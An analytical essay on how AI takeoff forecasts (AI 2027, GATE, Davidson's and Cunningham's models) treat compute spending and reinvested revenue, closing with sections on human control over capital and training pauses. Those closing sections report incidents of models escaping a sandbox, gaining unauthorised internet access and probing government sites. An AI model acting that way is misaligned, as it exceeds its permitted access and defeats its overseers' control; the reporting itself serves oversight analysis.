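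Dean's forecast for AI 2027 uses steady yearly multiples. The world's AI compute grows 2.25-fold a year, and the leading company's share of it grows 1.5-fold, so the leading company's compute grows about 3.4-fold:

compute after t years = starting compute × 3.4^t

After three years that is a factor of about 40. Dean derives the world figure from the supply chain. Each year chips become 1.35 times as efficient and production grows by a factor of 1.65, limited mainly by memory and packaging capacity. The implied spending on AI data centres is $400 billion in 2025, $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. In the scenario's main result, an AI company can run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027, using only 6% of its compute.

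Dean assumes buyers will pay for whatever the factories can make. The forecast includes revenue, which reaches $50 billion a year at the leading company by the end of 2026 and roughly triples each year. But the forecast bases compute growth on the supply chain and the company's share, so lower revenue would not automatically reduce it.

Dean gives the leading company 15 to 20 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2027, with about a fifth of them, 3 to 4 million, serving users. If revenue had tripled to $150 billion by then, each of those chips would bring in $37,500 to $50,000 a year. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's revenue was roughly $23,000 per chip serving users, if half its chips did so. Customers would have to pay about twice as much per chip as OpenAI's did then, or investors would have to cover the difference.

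Revenue and spending have both exceeded the path so far. Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026 were already running at $68 billion a year, and Epoch AI puts AI capital expenditure close to $1 trillion a year. But Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which draws on newer work by the AI Futures Project, puts growth in world AI compute at around 2.2-fold a year, about what Dean expected. If the spending and compute figures are both right, the extra money may have bought less compute than it would have at Dean's prices.

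The part of the path that comes from a company's growing share of the world's compute can't last, because a 20% share that grows 1.5-fold a year reaches 100% in four years. Once the top laboratories use much of the world's chip supply, Epoch AI expects their compute growth to slow towards the growth rate of total chip production.

The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote AI 2027, replaced its forecasting model in December 2025. The new model also takes compute as an input, but growth in compute can slow as developers reach limits on chips, energy and investment. It covers AI progress from automating all of a company's coding to choosing research directions better than any person, and then to superintelligence. The median date for a superhuman coder moved from 2027 or 2028 in the old model to 2032, mostly because the team changed how it models the automation of research.

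If investors stop funding more compute, the outcome depends on how quickly AI's research judgement improves. In some simulations, each doubling of AI capabilities still comes faster than the last. In others, the acceleration fades, and AI reaches superintelligence only after somebody buys more chips.

The model leaves out the economic loop, so Eli Lifland, one of its developers, adjusts its forecast by hand. With Lifland's settings, the model gives a 43% chance that superintelligence follows within three years of fully automated coding. Lifland raises this to 60%, and one of the biggest reasons is that AI might also automate chip design, chip production and the wider economy. The 60% therefore includes Lifland's judgement about effects that the model does not calculate.

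### What a slowdown in compute does to the dates

A preset path is useful because anyone can replace it with a lower one and see what changes. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) does this for METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months, while compute also grew at a steady rate.

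They assume that the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and that algorithmic efficiency improves only as fast as growing compute for experiments allows. This leads to a simple rule:

growth rate of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

Here γ measures how strongly the horizon responds to training compute, and λ/β measures how strongly algorithms respond to experiments. The paper uses about 0.45 for γ and, in an appendix, about 0.95 for λ/β, which makes the multiplier about 0.89. If compute grows 4-fold a year, the horizon grows about 3.4-fold a year. If compute only doubles each year, which is half the exponential growth rate, the horizon grows about 1.85-fold a year.

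For the lower path, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030, as reported by *The Information*, and assumed that growth would then continue at the 2029–2030 rate. On that path, growth slows from about 2028, and AI reaches a one-month horizon at a 50% success rate in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years.

A slowdown delays distant milestones the most. If the horizon doubles every 7 months until a slowdown and every 14 months afterwards, a milestone two doublings beyond the slowdown arrives 14 months late, and one ten doublings beyond it arrives almost six years late. The delays in the paper matter more than the dates, since the dates extend a trend that ended in 2025.

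Whitfill and colleagues found some evidence for the rule. They compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and the horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both. The largest models fell slightly below the line, and the researchers do not treat the evidence as decisive. If returns to compute do diminish, the delays get longer, and a one-week horizon would arrive seven years late instead of two.

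A bigger objection is that the paper assumes there is no software loop. In its main model, adding or improving researchers, whether human or AI, has no effect on algorithms. An appendix adds human researchers but not AI ones, and halving compute growth then cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Davidson and Houlden instead let AI labour grow and hold compute fixed. Each paper leaves out what the other studies, so neither result counts against the other.

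A slowdown is quite plausible. Europe 2031 projects that growth in world AI compute will fall from around 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. If a laboratory's share of that compute stayed the same, the growth rate of the horizon would fall by about 70% under Whitfill and colleagues' rule. More money would not quickly relieve such a shortage, so an assumption that appears to be about spending can actually be about manufacturing capacity.

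### Spending that responds to AI's success

A preset path leaves out the economic loop. Tom Davidson tried to include the loop in *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds*, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023.

Davidson built on Cotra's work, starting from the compute that would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas of 2020. The new model added AI's growing contribution to research on software and chips. It also added a rule for spending. Investment grows at one rate until AI can do a small but noticeable share of the economy's work, a point that Davidson calls "wake-up". After that it grows faster, until it reaches a ceiling:

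growth rate of spending = g₁ before wake-up, and g₂ after it

As a made-up example, suppose spending starts at $10 billion and grows 1.5-fold a year before wake-up and 3-fold a year after it. If wake-up comes after three years, spending in the fifth year is about $300 billion. If better AI brings wake-up forward by a year, it is about $600 billion. The model now includes the economic loop, because better AI doubles the budget. But the modeller still chose both growth rates, which determine most of the loop's strength. The implied spending in Davidson's model depends on the settings a user picks.

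The speed of takeoff is sensitive to this choice. Davidson's best guess was that training AGI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks. Crossing that gap takes about ten years if effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, and less than four if it grows 12-fold. With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted AGI in about 2040. The AI Futures Project notes that compute and algorithms have advanced faster than Davidson expected, and that updated versions of the model give median dates for AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

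A user has to set spending growth to zero to see what happens if investors stop. AI would still improve software and chip designs, so effective compute would keep growing, but crossing the gap would take longer. The rule can't produce this outcome by itself, because spending responds to what AI can do and not to profits, interest rates or share prices. It therefore leaves out events like OpenAI's reported decision to seek less money in 2026, which followed a fall in technology shares.

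Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' growth model ties investment to total output. A model could instead tie investment to one laboratory's revenue, in which case the laboratory's budget would shrink if customers left.

### Spending chosen by an ideal planner

Economists often avoid picking a rule by asking what a sensible decision-maker would do. Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), introduced in March 2025, is a model of this type that simulates the whole world economy.

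The decision-maker is a "social planner", an imaginary ruler who controls all the world's output and wants people to consume as much as possible over the long run. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), expresses this as maximising the total of everyone's satisfaction from consumption, with future years counting for less. Each year the planner has to stay within a budget:

consumption + compute hardware + hardware research + software research + other capital ≤ output

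Buying chips means consuming less today. In return, the planner gets AI that can do more kinds of work, and more copies of it, so output is higher later. The planner spends on chips until another dollar would do more good elsewhere. Ignoring physical limits, the resulting effective compute follows this equation:

growth rate of effective compute = growth rate of software efficiency − depreciation + new hardware

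Epoch AI reports that, with default settings, the planner immediately invests 20% of world output, or nearly $20 trillion a year, in AI development. Within two decades the world has enough effective compute to automate most tasks, even on conservative assumptions about research. During automation, the economy grows 2 to 20 times faster than its historical average of about 3% a year.

GATE has no investors who could lose confidence, but users can make the planner stop buying chips, which sets the last term in the equation to zero. If software efficiency grows at 50% a year and depreciation is 30%, effective compute still grows at 20%. But software progress in GATE depends on how much the planner spends on software research. If that spending stops as well, effective compute shrinks by 30% a year and the boom ends. GATE's acceleration therefore depends on continued investment throughout, unlike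 Davidson and Houlden's, which would continue through an investment freeze.

### GATE's trillions and actual spending

Three months later, in *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) looked more closely at the planner's choices. In their default simulation, the best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about 24% of world output and far more than even the largest technology companies were investing.

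| AI investment | Amount | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| GATE for 2025, default | $25 trillion | 24% |
| GATE for 2025, with cautious investors and research spillovers | about $16 trillion | about 15% |
| Dean's forecast for 2025 | $400 billion | 0.4% |
| Hyperscalers, 2025 | $416 billion | 0.4% |
| Hyperscalers, 2026 | $777 billion | 0.7% |

The hyperscaler figures are from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. They include some spending unrelated to AI and leave out other companies' AI spending, but correcting for these differences could not close the roughly sixtyfold gap.

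Much of the gap comes from who receives the benefits. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and Potlogea and Ho point out that AI able to do all of these workers' jobs would create value on that scale. If bringing full automation forward by one year were worth $50 trillion, a planner who cares about everyone would be willing to pay $25 trillion for it. A company that expected to keep 2% of the value (an illustrative figure), with the rest going to customers and competitors, would pay at most $1 trillion.

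Potlogea and Ho tested a version of this explanation by making the planner see only a tenth of the true effect of research spending, as a company might if rivals copied its discoveries. Investment in 2025 barely changed. This may be because the adjustment applies to research on software and hardware but not to buying chips, so the planner still counts the full social benefit of every data centre.

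Uncertainty about automation has a larger effect. In the default version, the planner knows that enough compute will eventually automate every task. Potlogea and Ho added a 50% chance that automation would get stuck at 30% of tasks. Together with the research adjustment, this cut investment from 24% of world output to around 15%, which is still about 16 times the roughly $1 trillion a year that Epoch AI reports. They also mention other possible reasons for lower investment, including fear of future regulation or taxes, the unknown cost of robots for physical work, and conformism.

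GATE also leaves out finance. Compute becomes more expensive when the planner expands it quickly, but the planner never has to borrow. The model has no interest rates, no lenders who want their money back within five years and no rival laboratories. A real laboratory that planned to spend a quarter of world output would have to persuade other people to give up that much consumption.

Potlogea and Ho say they can't identify the main cause of the gap. They take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, to be weighed against the harm AI might do. Alternatively, investors may see something the model leaves out. The simulation also has the economy growing 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely.

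Spending has moved towards GATE's figures since then, nearly doubling between 2025 and 2026. But the forecasts Vanguard collected show it levelling off at $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030, or about 1% of today's world output. GATE is useful for estimating what AI investment might be worth to everyone, but it is a poor forecast of what investors will fund.

### Questions for a new model

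The next takeoff model may not fit neatly into any of these types. It might freeze the compute for experiments but let the compute for running AI researchers grow, or follow a preset path until 2030 and a rule after that. These questions should still reveal what pays for the progress:

1. Does the modeller fix the number of dollars, chips or calculations? If it is dollars, how fast do chips get cheaper?
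2. What could make spending fall? If the answer is "nothing", the model can't describe a year in which AI improves but investors pull out.
3. What happens to the headline result if compute stops growing on the day AI takes over the research? If the acceleration disappears, it depended on money as well as on automation.
4. How much compute goes to customers? A laboratory that gives nearly all its chips to research needs either very high prices or patient investors.
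5. Did the estimates of software progress come from years in which compute was growing? If so, would the same algorithms have helped as much on a fixed number of chips?
6. If an agent chooses the spending, whose benefits does it count? A company, a government and an ideal planner would each stop buying chips at a different point.
7. How does the spending predicted for past years compare with what companies actually spent, and how far does the headline date move when the modeller puts in the real figures?

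## Calculating how much reinvested money adds to acceleration

Reinvested revenue improves AI but doesn't necessarily make it improve faster. Suppose a laboratory doubles its chips and trains a better model, but the model brings in only a tenth more revenue. The next chip purchase will be much smaller than the last, and progress will slow unless the laboratory gets money elsewhere.

Cunningham and colleagues write the requirement for a speed-up as a sum of three terms: the software loop, revenue spent on training compute and data, and revenue spent on compute for research. Progress keeps speeding up without outside help if the three add up to more than 1.

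### The software loop, step by step

Suppose first that a laboratory's staff and chips are fixed, and its algorithms become 1% more efficient. This changes the rate of new improvements in two ways. Past discoveries make the next ones easier or, more often, harder to find. Better algorithms also make AI more capable, so it does more research.

Let *s* be the percentage change in the flow of improvements that comes from past discoveries alone. The growth rate rises only if the flow increases by more than 1%, so the condition is:

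s + (response of improvements to capabilities × response of capabilities to efficiency) > 1

If s is 0.4, AI's contribution has to reach 0.6 to keep growth steady. A contribution of 0.3 is half of that, so the software loop has a strength of 0.5, where 1 is the threshold.

Nobody can observe s directly. Cunningham and colleagues therefore combine people, AI systems and experiments into one measure of research effort, and rewrite the strength of the loop as a product:

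software loop = return to research × research response × capability response

- The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. It already allows for ideas getting harder to find.
- The research response is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.
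- The capability response is how far the index rises when algorithms improve.

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency, the number of researchers and the number of chips for experiments have each roughly tripled every year. They set the capability response at 6.5, so the index rises by 6.5 times the natural logarithm (ln) of the factor by which effective compute grows, or about 4.5 points for a doubling and 15 points for a tenfold increase. With these two values, the research response has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which is the 15% threshold.

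To estimate the actual research response, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 index points since the company launched its coding agent in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is (ln 4)/16, or about 0.087 (9%) per point. Multiplying this by 6.5 gives a software loop of 0.56.

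That figure could easily be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high, and a METR survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold. A twofold gain would halve the software loop to 0.28. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, researchers would have had to become about 12 times as productive.

The value used for the return to research might instead be too low. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts algorithmic progress across all stages of training at tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled each year, the return would be about 2.1 and the software loop 1.18, which is enough for acceleration without reinvested money. Whitfill and Cunningham, two of the paper's nine authors, call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

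### Adding reinvested revenue

Now let the laboratory spend its revenue on compute. The new quantity is the revenue response, which is the proportional rise in revenue caused by one more index point. It enters twice, because compute helps both to train models and to do research:

training term = revenue response × (capability response to training compute + capability response to data)

research-compute term = return to research × compute's share of research spending × revenue response × capability response

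The calculation uses the share of spending because a laboratory that spends its money well puts it where it helps most. If two-thirds of the research budget goes to compute, 1% more compute should raise research effort by about two-thirds of 1%. If managers were wrong about what helps, the shares would be misleading, since they would reflect only what the managers believed.

These terms can be added to the software loop because all three describe growth in capabilities. To add them, we assume capabilities are growing at a steady rate and calculate how much growth each route would support. Growth stays steady if the routes together support exactly the present rate, and speeds up if they support more. If either past discoveries or the training term exceeds 1 alone, it could drive acceleration without the others, so the sum is needed only when neither does.

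Cunningham and colleagues don't estimate the two economic terms. They focus on the software loop because it is simpler and they expect large economic loops to be slower, and they leave the full estimate to future work. Their finding that AI is below the threshold today therefore applies only to a laboratory whose compute doesn't grow.

### A worked example

This illustrative calculation uses round numbers to show how the terms behave. It keeps Cunningham and colleagues' values for the software loop and assumes that revenue triples each year. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. If better AI caused all of the revenue growth, the revenue response would be (ln 3)/14, or about 0.078.

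The example also assumes that compute takes two-thirds of research spending. It leaves out data, so the total is somewhat too low if revenue also buys useful data.

| Route | Calculation | Strength | Index points supported by a 14-point rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software loop | 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 | 0.56 | 7.9 |
| Revenue to training compute | 0.078 × 6.5 | 0.51 | 7.1 |
| Revenue to research compute | 1 × ⅔ × 0.078 × 6.5 | 0.34 | 4.8 |
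| Total | | 1.41 | 19.8 |

The last column shows what the strengths mean. When the index rises 14 points in a year, revenue triples. The extra revenue pays for three times the training compute, which adds 7.1 points, and three times the research compute. Along with the software loop, this supports a rise of nearly 20 points, which is more than the original 14, so progress accelerates.

Past growth provides a check on the capability response of 6.5. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. With that response, those inputs should have raised the index by 16 to 18 points a year, a little more than the observed 14.

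The example may count some progress twice. The research response should measure the effect of a better model with everything else held constant, but engineers have also been using much more AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If part of the fourfold productivity gain came from that extra compute, that part belongs in the research-compute term, and the software loop is weaker than 0.56.

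### How much revenue better AI causes

The total depends heavily on how much of the revenue growth better AI caused. If better AI caused a third of it, the two economic terms fall to 0.17 and 0.11, and the total falls to about 0.85. Progress would then slow unless outside money or more human researchers made up the difference. With revenue tripling each year, the total passes 1 only if better AI caused more than about 51% of the growth.

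Faster revenue growth makes the condition easier to meet. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined run-rate revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.1-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at a pace of 7.5-fold a year from January to August 2026.

| Revenue growth a year | All caused by better AI | Half | A third | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.41 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
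| 7.5-fold | 2.12 | 1.34 | 1.08 | 0.56 |

The other likely cause of revenue growth is diffusion, meaning that more people and companies adopt existing AI. You and Bye think revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while if models stopped improving tomorrow. But a better model can also start a new wave of adoption, as coding agents did around the end of 2025. Revenue from people who adopt those agents a year later is partly the result of the earlier improvement, so a calculation that matches each year's revenue with the same year's index would miss that effect.

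*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses weekly sales on OpenRouter to measure how quickly an unchanged model loses revenue share. Software developers on this marketplace can switch between AI models by changing one line of code. A leading model's share of revenue halved within twelve weeks of its launch period, and after a year it kept about 4%. Newer models from other companies took four-fifths of the lost share.

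This is good evidence that being more capable than rivals brings in revenue, at least from customers who can switch easily. It is weaker evidence about whether AI as a whole will accelerate. If Anthropic wins a customer from OpenAI, Anthropic can buy more chips and OpenAI fewer. If every laboratory gains 14 points in the same year, their relative positions don't change, and the industry earns more only if customers as a group spend more. An estimate of how much revenue rises with capability can therefore be much too high for the industry if it is based on one company's sales.

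Zhang and colleagues also found that the median leading model still on sale after a year earned about as much as before, because total spending on the marketplace had grown about twelvefold. The added spending went to newer models, but customers might have bought more of the old ones if the newer ones had never appeared. To measure the revenue response, researchers would need to know how much customers would have spent in that case, which they can't determine from market shares.

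Some improvements even reduce revenue. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026) gives the examples of tools that use fewer tokens and software that sends easy requests to cheaper models.

The revenue response also depends on what AI gets better at. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. If AI became far better at making training code run faster but no better at anything customers wanted, the software loop could strengthen while the revenue response stayed near zero. A model that was excellent at office work but poor at research could instead strengthen only the economic terms.

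A delayed release might help to separate these causes. If a laboratory held back a stronger model for six months for reasons unrelated to demand, researchers could compare its sales with those of laboratories that released theirs. That would still only measure how one company's sales respond to a better model. To estimate the response of the whole industry's sales, researchers would need to study periods when all the leading models improved unusually fast or slowly.

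### When investors supply the money

Cunningham and colleagues assume that inputs grow in step with output, so 1% more revenue leads to 1% more new compute. This would be reasonable for a company that always spent half its revenue on chips. The assumption is harder to justify when investors fund part of the spending, as they did at both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025.

Suppose a laboratory has $10 billion of revenue and $10 billion from investors, and spends it all on compute. Revenue then rises by 10%, to $11 billion. Three reactions by investors are possible:

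| Investors' money after the rise | New budget | Rise in budget | Total in the worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion (no reaction) | $21 billion | 5% | 0.99 |
| $11 billion (in step with revenue) | $22 billion | 10% | 1.41 |
| $13 billion (greater optimism) | $24 billion | 20% | 2.26 |

Investors who don't react to changes in revenue halve the strength of the economic terms, and the total falls just below 1. Investors who treat a good year as a sign of better ones to come double the strength of those terms. These optimistic investors could also amplify a fall in revenue. If revenue fell by 10% and they cut their contribution by 30% in response, the budget would fall by 20%.

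US figures suggest that spending has responded somewhat less than one for one to revenue. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that spending on AI compute grew by more than 140%, or about 2.4-fold, in both 2024 and 2025. Compared with You and Bye's revenue figures, this implies a response of about 0.8 in 2024 and 0.6 in 2025, which would put the total in the worked example between 1.07 and 1.24. This is only a rough check, because the revenue comes from two companies and the spending from the whole country. It also can't show which caused the other.

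Physical computing capacity grew by more than 200% a year, faster than spending, because chips improved. Much of that improvement came from chip companies whose human engineers would have designed better chips anyway. That part comes from outside the economic loop, so a calculation that credits it to AI revenue overstates the loop's strength.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the revenue response can also be read as a budget response, which includes fundraising. A better model then strengthens the loop if it leads investors to contribute, even before any customer pays. This reading fits how laboratories have operated, but it makes the response even harder to measure. Investors also react to interest rates, rival companies and share prices, and the money they contribute for those reasons is exogenous to the loop.

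### An economy that saves automatically

Davidson and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a whole economy in their paper on explosive growth. In their model, progress in one field of research can speed up progress in others. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising, if the technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

Suppose a 1% improvement in software raises the flow of new improvements by 0.6% in software and 0.5% in chip design, and a 1% improvement in chip design raises it by 0.6% in chip design and 0.5% in software. Neither field could sustain acceleration alone, because 0.6 is less than 1. But if both improve by 1%, the flow of improvements in each rises by 1.1%, and growth speeds up. With any number of fields, the condition for acceleration is that the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix of these responses exceeds 1,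 and here it is 1.1.

Explosive growth can require automating only a small share of tasks. The paper's thresholds are 13%, 17% and 20%, and a simplified calculation gives the same three numbers. The calculation uses rough estimates from Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) that each doubling of cumulative research effort has recently doubled chip technology about five times and software about once.

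Suppose AI does a share *f* of research tasks, and each doubling of the AI workforce raises research effort by f doublings. The loop explodes if f times the total number of doublings exceeds 1:

- With chip technology alone, f × 5 has to exceed 1, so the threshold is 20%.
- With chip technology and software, f × (5 + 1) has to exceed 1, so the threshold is about 17%.
- With an economic loop that adds another 1.5 doublings in the quantity of chips, the threshold is 1/7.5, or about 13%. The 1.5 is an assumption, chosen to show how large the economic loop would have to be.

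The thresholds in this simplified version are low mostly because the return to chip research is high. Forethought expects that return to fall as easy discoveries run out and suggests a value of about 4, which would raise the first two thresholds to 25% and 20%.

In one simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and automate 5% of tasks in other sectors. The simulation reaches a singularity, where the equations go to infinity, within six years. In the simplified calculation, full automation of software contributes 1 × 1, which exactly meets the threshold. Automating 5% of chip research adds 0.05 × 5, which raises the total above the threshold to 1.25.

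In Davidson and colleagues' model, higher output automatically finances more research and more capital. It has no investors who can decline to invest or lenders who can demand repayment, so modeling a loss of confidence would require changing the equations. Potlogea and Ho, by contrast, let users of GATE add uncertainty that makes investors more cautious.

The 17% and 20% thresholds also depend on someone buying chips, although they seem to leave finance out, because a better chip design doesn't improve the chips already in a data centre. If buyers kept their spending constant, they could gradually replace old chips with better ones, and the chip technology loop could continue. If they stopped buying, only the software loop would be left. With a return of 1, even complete automation of software research would then bring growth only to the threshold, and the simulation would no longer produce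 an explosion.

### Bottlenecks that money can relieve

A common objection to forecasts of acceleration is that research has bottlenecks. If two processes each account for half the cost of a training run and AI makes one of them free, the run still costs half as much as before. Only improvements to the other process can then reduce the cost further.

Experiments could be a bottleneck of this kind. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily researchers' thinking can replace research compute, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Cunningham and colleagues consider the results inconclusive and suggest that a laboratory could randomly give teams different amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply, ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of each.

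This objection weakens the software loop much more than the economic loop, because money can buy the missing chips. Suppose scarce experiments halved the software term in the worked example to 0.28 and raised compute's share of research spending from two-thirds to nine-tenths. The research-compute term would rise to 0.46, and the total would be 1.25. Progress would still accelerate, but it would depend much more on revenue and investors.

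Extra money helps less when permits, electricity or chip-making machines are in short supply. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If only half of any extra spending bought more chips and the rest went on higher prices, the total in the worked example would fall from 1.41 to 0.99.

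Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if AI automates tasks fast enough. This is plausible for research tasks, where a bottleneck disappears once AI can do the work, but less convincing for a planning hearing, because the people holding it may not want it automated.

### Loops that take longer each time

How fast progress accelerates also depends on how long each turn of the loop takes, which the condition leaves out. A loop with a strength of 1.41 might take three months or three years per turn. Over the next two years, even a strong economic loop might add little beyond the chips that companies have already ordered.

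Turns may also get longer as projects grow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long companies have to wait for compute at different scales:

| Compute investment | Main constraint | Estimated wait |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About six months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
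| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new leading-edge chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the length of a turn. If a loop multiplies compute tenfold each turn and the turns take two, three and four years, compute grows 3.2-fold a year in the first turn, 2.2-fold in the second and 1.8-fold in the third. To keep the yearly rate steady, each turn would have to multiply compute by much more than the last. Epoch AI calculated that a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035, rather than around 2030 as the trend at the time implied.

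Epoch AI also expects investors to proceed in stages. They might pay for ten times as much compute, then wait to see what the resulting AI earns before deciding on the next tenfold increase. Longer waits would therefore delay both the chips and the evidence investors need.

There are good replies to this. Investors could judge a model's value from tests before it earns anything, and developers could apply for permits before they have all the money. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, rather than the more usual one to two years. Spending has also grown faster than Epoch AI's trend, in which OpenAI's compute stock grew about 2.2-fold a year. OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 was about three times its 2025 cloud bill. But the longest waits are for power plants and chip factories, so a slowdown might not appear until the industry has used up existing capacity.

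### Running out of GDP

AI revenue can't grow much faster than the economy forever. If revenue at the leading laboratories kept tripling every year, it would match today's world economy in about six years, according to a calculation by You and Bye, who don't consider this a reasonable forecast. Either growth slows before then, or AI changes the economy so much that today's total is no longer a useful limit.

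Investment faces a similar limit. If AI capital spending is about 1% of world output and grows 2.4-fold a year while the economy stays the same size, it reaches 100% in a little over five years.

The revenue response should therefore fall as AI companies grow. A small company can triple its sales by taking money from other companies' budgets, but an industry as large as the economy can grow only if the economy does. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives who expected AI to raise their firms' output by an average of 0.8% over three years. If the index rose 42 points in that time, output would respond by about 0.0002 per point, compared with 0.078 for revenue in the worked example. The economic terms would then add only about 0.002 to the software loop.

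The executives may be far too cautious. Nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years, so they had little experience to base a forecast on. AI that could do most jobs would raise output by much more than 0.8%, and Davidson and colleagues' model shows how higher output could then pay for further growth.

If AI investment rose from 1% to 10% of world output, it could pay for ten times as much compute even if the economy didn't grow and chips got no cheaper. With a capability response of 6.5, ten times the training compute would add about 15 points to the index, or roughly a year of recent progress. The same increase in research compute would add about 10 more points if compute made up two-thirds of research spending. Reinvestment could therefore speed up AI for several years before GDP became the main constraint, but investors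 would have to increase spending tenfold before AI had made the economy any larger.

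## Checking whether people still decide where the capital goes

A tenfold rise in AI investment would need thousands of signatures on budgets, leases, loans and share purchases. A signature shows that somebody approved a decision, but not that they controlled it. At Larkmoor, an AI system might draft 400 orders for chips in a year and a human finance director might sign them all. The signatures would look the same whether the director had studied every order and agreed with it or had stopped reading them early in the year.

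Counting refusals helps tell these cases apart, as long as somebody also audits the orders. If an auditor finds that 5% of the 400 orders were bad, an attentive director would have refused about 20. A director who refused none was not exercising much control. Without the audit, a year with no refusals could mean that the AI system writes good orders.

The director also needs information that doesn't come from the AI system. Someone who reads only the system's summaries can catch an arithmetic error but will probably miss a bad forecast of demand. Talking to customers and getting quotes from other suppliers would help.

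Even a well-informed director has little control if refusing would do the company too much harm. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, a loss the company could not have withstood, and Altman was back within five days.

### Stopping a training run

The people who run the chips can act fastest. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A research manager with access to such a system can stop an experiment before the finance department hears about it.

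OpenAI paused model training more than once in 2026. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again as new problems emerged.

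During the September pause, OpenAI also delayed a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised concerns (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. This is good evidence of real control, because the company acted on its researchers' objection at some commercial cost.

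OpenAI could afford the September pause. If half of its planned $50 billion of compute spending for 2026 went to research, eleven days of research compute cost about $750 million. The pause probably cost much less, since it covered only the most capable models and researchers could use the chips for other work.

Stopping a run doesn't stop the supply of chips. OpenAI still owed rent during the pause, and its suppliers could keep installing equipment. If its compute was growing threefold a year, it would have had about 3% more by the end of the eleven days.

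### Anthropic's delay and its release pause

Chief executives can stop larger projects. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from general data. Amodei (2026) explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and better secure its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. No incident had forced the decision. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to safety projects.

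Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would lose trust for very little gain. Independent evaluators working inside the company could settle this by checking how it was using its chips.

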